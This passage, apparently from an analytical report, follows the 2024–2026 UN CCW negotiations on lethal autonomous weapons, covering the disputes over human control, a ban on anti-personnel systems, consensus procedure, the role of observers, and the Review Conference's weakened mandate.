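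The ICRC offered what seems the best solution. It told the Group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The soldiers with the farmland drone can't steer it once it is circling, but they can still control what it is likely to hit by sending it over an empty field for twenty minutes instead of over a village for a day. On this view, Singapore's air-defence crew can also comply if it has dealt with the risk to airliners before switching to automatic.

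Pakistan had drawn a compatible distinction between judgement and control in 2025. Judgement means answering the legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers, for instance by setting the weapon's limits or calling off the attack.

Greece and Canada preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the proposed text also made the human role clear. The final wording therefore weakens human control less than it appears to, though it leaves governments plenty of room to interpret it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the adoption that it reads "control and human judgment" as setting no standard beyond existing IHL and as not requiring constant direct control.

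### Weapons that target people

In August 2024, several delegations asked for stronger language against anti-personnel LAWS, which target human beings. Neither the July text nor the December 2025 text contained a ban on these weapons.

The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people begins with the difficulty of describing a lawful human target to a machine. A tank remains a military object, but a person's status depends on what he or she is doing, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is protected from that moment. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. Article 36 also objects that reducing people to objects for a sensor is an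 affront to human dignity, an ethical objection that would hold even if the sensors were perfect.

Opponents answered that the Group should clarify how existing IHL applies rather than add new prohibitions. Israel's argument about military objectives would extend to combatants, since they are lawful targets. By that reasoning, if an army may attack a soldier, the type of weapon should not matter. The argument is consistent, but it assumes that the weapon can stop its attack when the soldier surrenders. A ban would also have a military drawback, since it would rule out some attacks that might be lawful, such as one on an isolated trench with no civilians for miles.

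In August 2026 the ICRC proposed adding a ban on LAWS that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase echoes the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ban would still allow an attack on a crewed tank, because the target profile represents the tank.

The ICRC also wanted to limit LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. This delay between the human decision and the strike makes the bus more dangerous to target than the tank, which is a good answer to Israel's complaint that IHL treats all military objectives alike. Earlier drafts had included the restriction, and the December text had a looser version that referred to "military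 objects". The draft report of July 2026 contained neither the restriction nor a ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted restrictions as applying to systems that cannot comply with international law.

### Human rights law and ethics

In August 2024, the 16 states wanted the text to draw on much more than IHL, including human rights law, the UN Charter, international criminal law, environmental rules, arms-trade rules and ethics. Human rights law matters most in policing, where it allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that fires when an object matches a profile would be unlikely to meet that test. Israel was still objecting in 2026 that a text about armed conflict should not import obligations from other bodies of law.

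The 16 made some progress at first. The December 2025 text referred to "international law, in particular IHL" and called for "due regard for ethical considerations". It also included a version of the Martens clause, which some delegations had requested in August 2024. The clause is an old provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case.

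According to Human Rights Watch, the September 2026 report dropped the reference to ethics and narrowed the law in question to IHL. In den Bosch used slightly broader wording when he told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Panama and Bangladesh had pointed out that IHL is not the only law that applies in war, so a government could still argue that this phrase includes human rights law.

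### Testing, reviews, bias and accountability

Delegations found it easier to agree on the remaining measures, partly because many of them restated existing duties or practices that careful armies already follow. Testing in realistic conditions and legal reviews both had significant support. In a legal review, a state checks before adopting a new weapon whether IHL would forbid its use. These reviews are a weak check on unwilling governments. Additional Protocol I makes them compulsory only for its parties, and Türkiye is not one. Russia said in March 2024 that a failed review does not automatically prohibit a weapon and that states need not publish the results.

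Reviews may also become harder to carry out. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the adopted definition covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together". A sensor or database might then need its own review merely because it could feed a weapon's targeting. The December 2025 text called for a new review whenever a modification significantly changed how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but 한겨레21 reports that this clause was among those cut. It would have been useful for weapons that receive regular software updates.

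The July text asked states to look for "unwanted" bias in data sets. Several delegations objected that no bias is wanted and asked for stronger language on race and gender. The December text changed the word to "unintended". Article 36 thought that checking data could never be enough when an error kills someone, and saw this as another reason to ban weapons that target people.

Accountability was the least contentious issue, since everyone could accept that responsibility stays with humans and cannot be transferred to a machine. Some delegations wanted the July text to go beyond internal reporting of incidents and include investigations and criminal penalties. By December 2025, the text required effective mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action". However, Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the final session in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that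 the loss of traceability and explainability had weakened the basis for investigating accidents.

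## Seeking agreement by consensus

The CCW's parties decide by consensus. A majority vote might have saved some of the clauses that the Group dropped in September 2026 despite support from many delegations. The chair reads out a proposal and asks whether he may take it that the meeting agrees. If nobody objects, he declares the matter decided. Silence counts as consent, so a government with doubts can stay silent and then record its own reading of the text, as Türkiye did. The parties sometimes follow the same method in writing. According to a United Nations transcript, in June 2026 they endorsed the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoeni as president of the Review Conference through a "silence procedure", under which a nomination stands unless a party objects before a deadline.

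The consensus rule gives the most influence to governments that can accept having no result. A government that thinks existing law is enough loses little if the talks fail, while one that wants a treaty needs every other government to agree. The easiest way to get that agreement is to delete or blur whatever any government dislikes. In August 2024, Russia said that the Group was unlikely to reach consensus on predictability and the related terms, so it proposed deleting the sentence, Varella reports. Russia's objection alone could prevent that consensus. Before the final session in 2026, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

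In den Bosch's principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed had a similar effect. It let governments try out wording without committing themselves, which was useful early on, but it also left every paragraph open until the last evening. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

### How the 30 August draft was made

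The Group spent nearly three of its five days in August 2024 on the characterization, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024). After two revisions failed to settle it, In den Bosch moved the discussion from the plenary, which every delegation can follow, to private consultations. The campaign says that only a small, select group of states took part. He showed the result on screen on Friday afternoon, with about an hour of meeting time left.

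Panama objected that the new paragraph contained language nobody had discussed in plenary and kept wording that several delegations had opposed the day before. It also protested that the paragraph dropped "nominal human input" and "human intervention", which most of the room supported. Panama said the Group could not "just give preference to one very small group of states". Panama and Costa Rica said they had been active in the Group but had no part in the consultations. The ICRC regretted that most delegations had not seen exactly how the text was produced.

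In den Bosch gave a calmer account in the United Nations summary of the session. He described several rounds and formats of consultation, and recorded that some delegations had defended the new text as an attempt at compromise that drew on a better understanding of each other's positions, while several others reserved the right to comment because they were seeing it for the first time. He pointed out that over the week the Group had completed a first reading of the entire draft and discussed every major issue. He said this had clarified positions and would make it easier to identify what remained to be resolved.

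The two accounts agree on most of the facts. In den Bosch did not deny holding private talks, and his critics did not deny that he was looking for a compromise. Private talks are normal in diplomacy and probably necessary, since few governments will give up a position in front of 74 other parties and campaigners. But active supporters of the deleted words were missing from these talks, which could therefore establish what the reluctant governments would accept but could hardly produce a compromise between the two sides.

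The claim by in den Bosch that positions became clearer is believable, because he could name four specific issues that still divided the Group. The draft committed nobody, since the Group did not have to adopt a report that year. Some of its wording, such as "military", was gone by December 2025. But "nominal human input" was still missing then, so part of Panama's complaint still applied.

### The dispute over agreed language

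Russia, the United States, India and Israel wanted the Group to keep to language it had already agreed in earlier reports. Russia recalled how much work that language had taken and saw no need to start again. The United States wanted to avoid "rehashing old debates". This position makes some sense under a consensus rule, because each sentence took a lot of work to agree, and a government that reopens one invites others to reopen the rest. The draft's section on accountability met little opposition in August, largely because most of its paragraphs repeated agreed language or existing duties.

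Pakistan replied that if the parties had only wanted their old conclusions again, delegates could have readopted them on the first day. The Group had three years, and now also hindsight and comments from organizations such as the ICRC. Austria agreed, and thought the airless late-night sessions of 2023 were a reason to look at their results again. Other delegations wanted to turn general statements from the earlier reports into clear prohibitions and duties.

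Pakistan had the better argument, since the parties had told the Group to build on its earlier conclusions. Old language also settles less than its defenders suggest, as the later dispute over the 2019 report's wording showed. Neither camp applied the principle consistently. In September 2026, Austria defended long-standing text against Israel and the United States in a dispute over the clause on anticipating a weapon's effects.

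### Who may speak

The consensus rule also covers procedure, and Russia used this against the observers. At the start of the August 2024 session, Russia said that by its reading of the rules of procedure, non-governmental and regional organizations must not speak in official plenary meetings, "politicise" the work or accuse any state party. Stop Killer Robots and other observers nevertheless delivered statements that week.

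The dispute caused more disruption at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, from 13 to 15 November 2024. Each annual meeting begins by confirming the rules of procedure, which is normally a formality, but any party can refuse. Russia would agree only if non-governmental bodies accepted new limits, under which they could attend, submit papers and make one informal statement each, in a special segment after the states had finished every substantive item. Russia argued that Chapter 10 of the rules, which deals with observers, is vague, and that observers had politicized earlier meetings.

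*CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) names eleven delegations that rejected the proposal, including Austria, Germany, Japan and Peru. The United States was among them, so the split over observers did not match the split over the weapons. Austria said that any party could already raise a point of order against an improper statement, and that the ICRC and campaign groups had been instrumental in creating the convention. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily. After hours of closed-door talks, the parties had still not confirmed the rules, and they held the meeting informally.

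Delegations had lost most of the first day and hurried through their statements on the second. They still heard In den Bosch's report on the Group's year, and a United Nations transcript refers to a final report that repeated the instruction for the Group to report to the Review Conference. The dispute therefore took up time and shortened the debate but did not stop the Group's work. A year later the parties skipped their general debate. Reaching Critical Will timed the 2025 meeting at 31 minutes, during which the parties adopted a report and set the dates for 2026.

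Russia set out its case more fully in September 2026, at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. It said it did not oppose observers taking part, especially on technical questions, but that their accusations against states in 2022 and 2023 had undermined the work. Chapter 10 gave observers no automatic right to speak. Russia agreed to confirm the rules for that meeting only, and warned that the confirmation would be "null and void" if observers made accusations.

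The limits Russia proposed in 2024 went much further than its complaint. A chair can reasonably ask speakers to keep to the subject, but under Russia's limits even the ICRC could have commented on a draft only after states had finished discussing it.

### Geneva or New York

These delays gave treaty supporters another reason to turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots urged states to adopt an Assembly resolution in autumn 2024 to start negotiations. The Secretary-General had pointed to the Assembly's "near universal membership and wide substantive scope", which would let it take up policing and human rights as well as war. Brazil acknowledged that the Group's great advantage was that it included all the major stakeholders, but said this was not an absolute value and did not excuse endless delay. It wanted states to explore every option.

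Other governments feared that a second forum would produce rival rules. In November 2024 China, France, India, Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States and others called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate forum. Canada called it "an appropriate forum", which left room for other forums. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but still opposed leaving the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, it argued that splitting the talks would deepen divisions. The Republic of Korea wanted every major state in the process so that the results would be practical and effective.

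The Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. An autonomous weapons treaty could likewise fail to include the most advanced arms producers. It might still be worth having, because these weapons are much easier to obtain than nuclear ones. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, says that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some of them. Rules on manufacture and sale could therefore help even if Russia and the United States did not join. The CCW includes both states, but because it works by consensus, it can adopt only rules that they accept.

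On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. For the time being, the Assembly chose informal consultations over negotiations, and states held them in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots regretted that a few states, most of them with an interest in developing the weapons, had made the resolution far less ambitious. The majority could have outvoted these states, but a resolution with few supporters among the military powers would have carried less weight.

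Austria and New Zealand presented the consultations as a complement to the Group, and In den Bosch briefed participants on the Group's work. The consultations were open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW, and Ireland welcomed the chance to discuss concerns "beyond IHL considerations". This put human rights and ethics on the agenda, though drafting remained with the Group in Geneva.

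### The report of September 2026

The Group used all thirty of its formal days. Delegations received the draft final report only on the morning of 31 August 2026, when the last session opened, and adopted it by consensus on the evening of Friday, 4 September.

It recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that the conference decide, again by consensus, how the Group's work might continue. A government could accept both recommendations without committing itself to a treaty.

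In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", though he acknowledged that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions. Austria found the report "quite below our expectations" but said the common understanding in it was "no minor feat". The American delegation was more positive, particularly about the characterization and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. The main benefit of consensus was that the governments most doubtful about new rules had accepted a common description of the weapons.

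They disagreed about what should follow. Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. Panama suggested that if the parties did renew the old mandate, the Group should meet for no more than five days a year. Panama also raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, although such a conference might well work by consensus too.

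### What Russia and the United States wanted

Russia had not announced a position before the Review Conference, but it had given its arguments in September. It repeated that existing law is enough, and said that LAWS had big advantages and could reduce the kind of harm IHL exists to prevent, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia did want the Group to continue, as "a forum for discussions".

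The United States also argued that international law already provides a framework for warfare, and preferred guidelines. It proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report. In September its delegates had said more time was necessary because the Group had not finished working out how existing rules apply, or when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. They suggested subgroups of legal and technical specialists, more sessions each year, and voluntary exchanges about how armed forces carry out their duties.

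The point about unfinished work is fair, and France listed some of the same gaps while remaining willing to negotiate, but it only supports a longer timetable. Diplomats can spend five years on a binding text as easily as on guidelines, so the American case against binding rules still depended on the claim that existing law is enough. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), offers another motive, that both countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons.

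### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia delayed it on the first day by objecting to the agenda. There were several proposals besides the American one. Thoeni, who was presiding, proposed spending two years negotiating a legally binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had also called for negotiations, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United Kingdom, Germany and France proposed negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

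About 100 of the 128 parties supported binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report. Løvold followed how the wording nevertheless changed during the week:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
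| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then no presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His account of the closed-door talks relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. By that account, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind, and Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Reuters, which had no stake in the outcome, also reported that Russia took the floor repeatedly on Friday with objections and small amendments. The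 evidence that Russia forced the last changes is therefore fairly good. Løvold blames the United States equally in his title, but he describes only Russian objections in the final hours.

Diplomats emerged with the compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, giving themselves until 2028 to draft the rules. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the conference left it to the Group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Because the Group works by consensus, any party can block that recommendation.

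The change of verb may matter less than the fight over it suggests. The Group had drafted a full text under the equally cautious "formulate", and it must now produce an instrument rather than only elements of one. Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because those words would have given the next round a direction. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC regretted the decision and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

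Brazil, Austria and every other supporter of a treaty had the same veto as Russia that night, but none of them used it to block the weaker text. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had given his reason on Friday: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."
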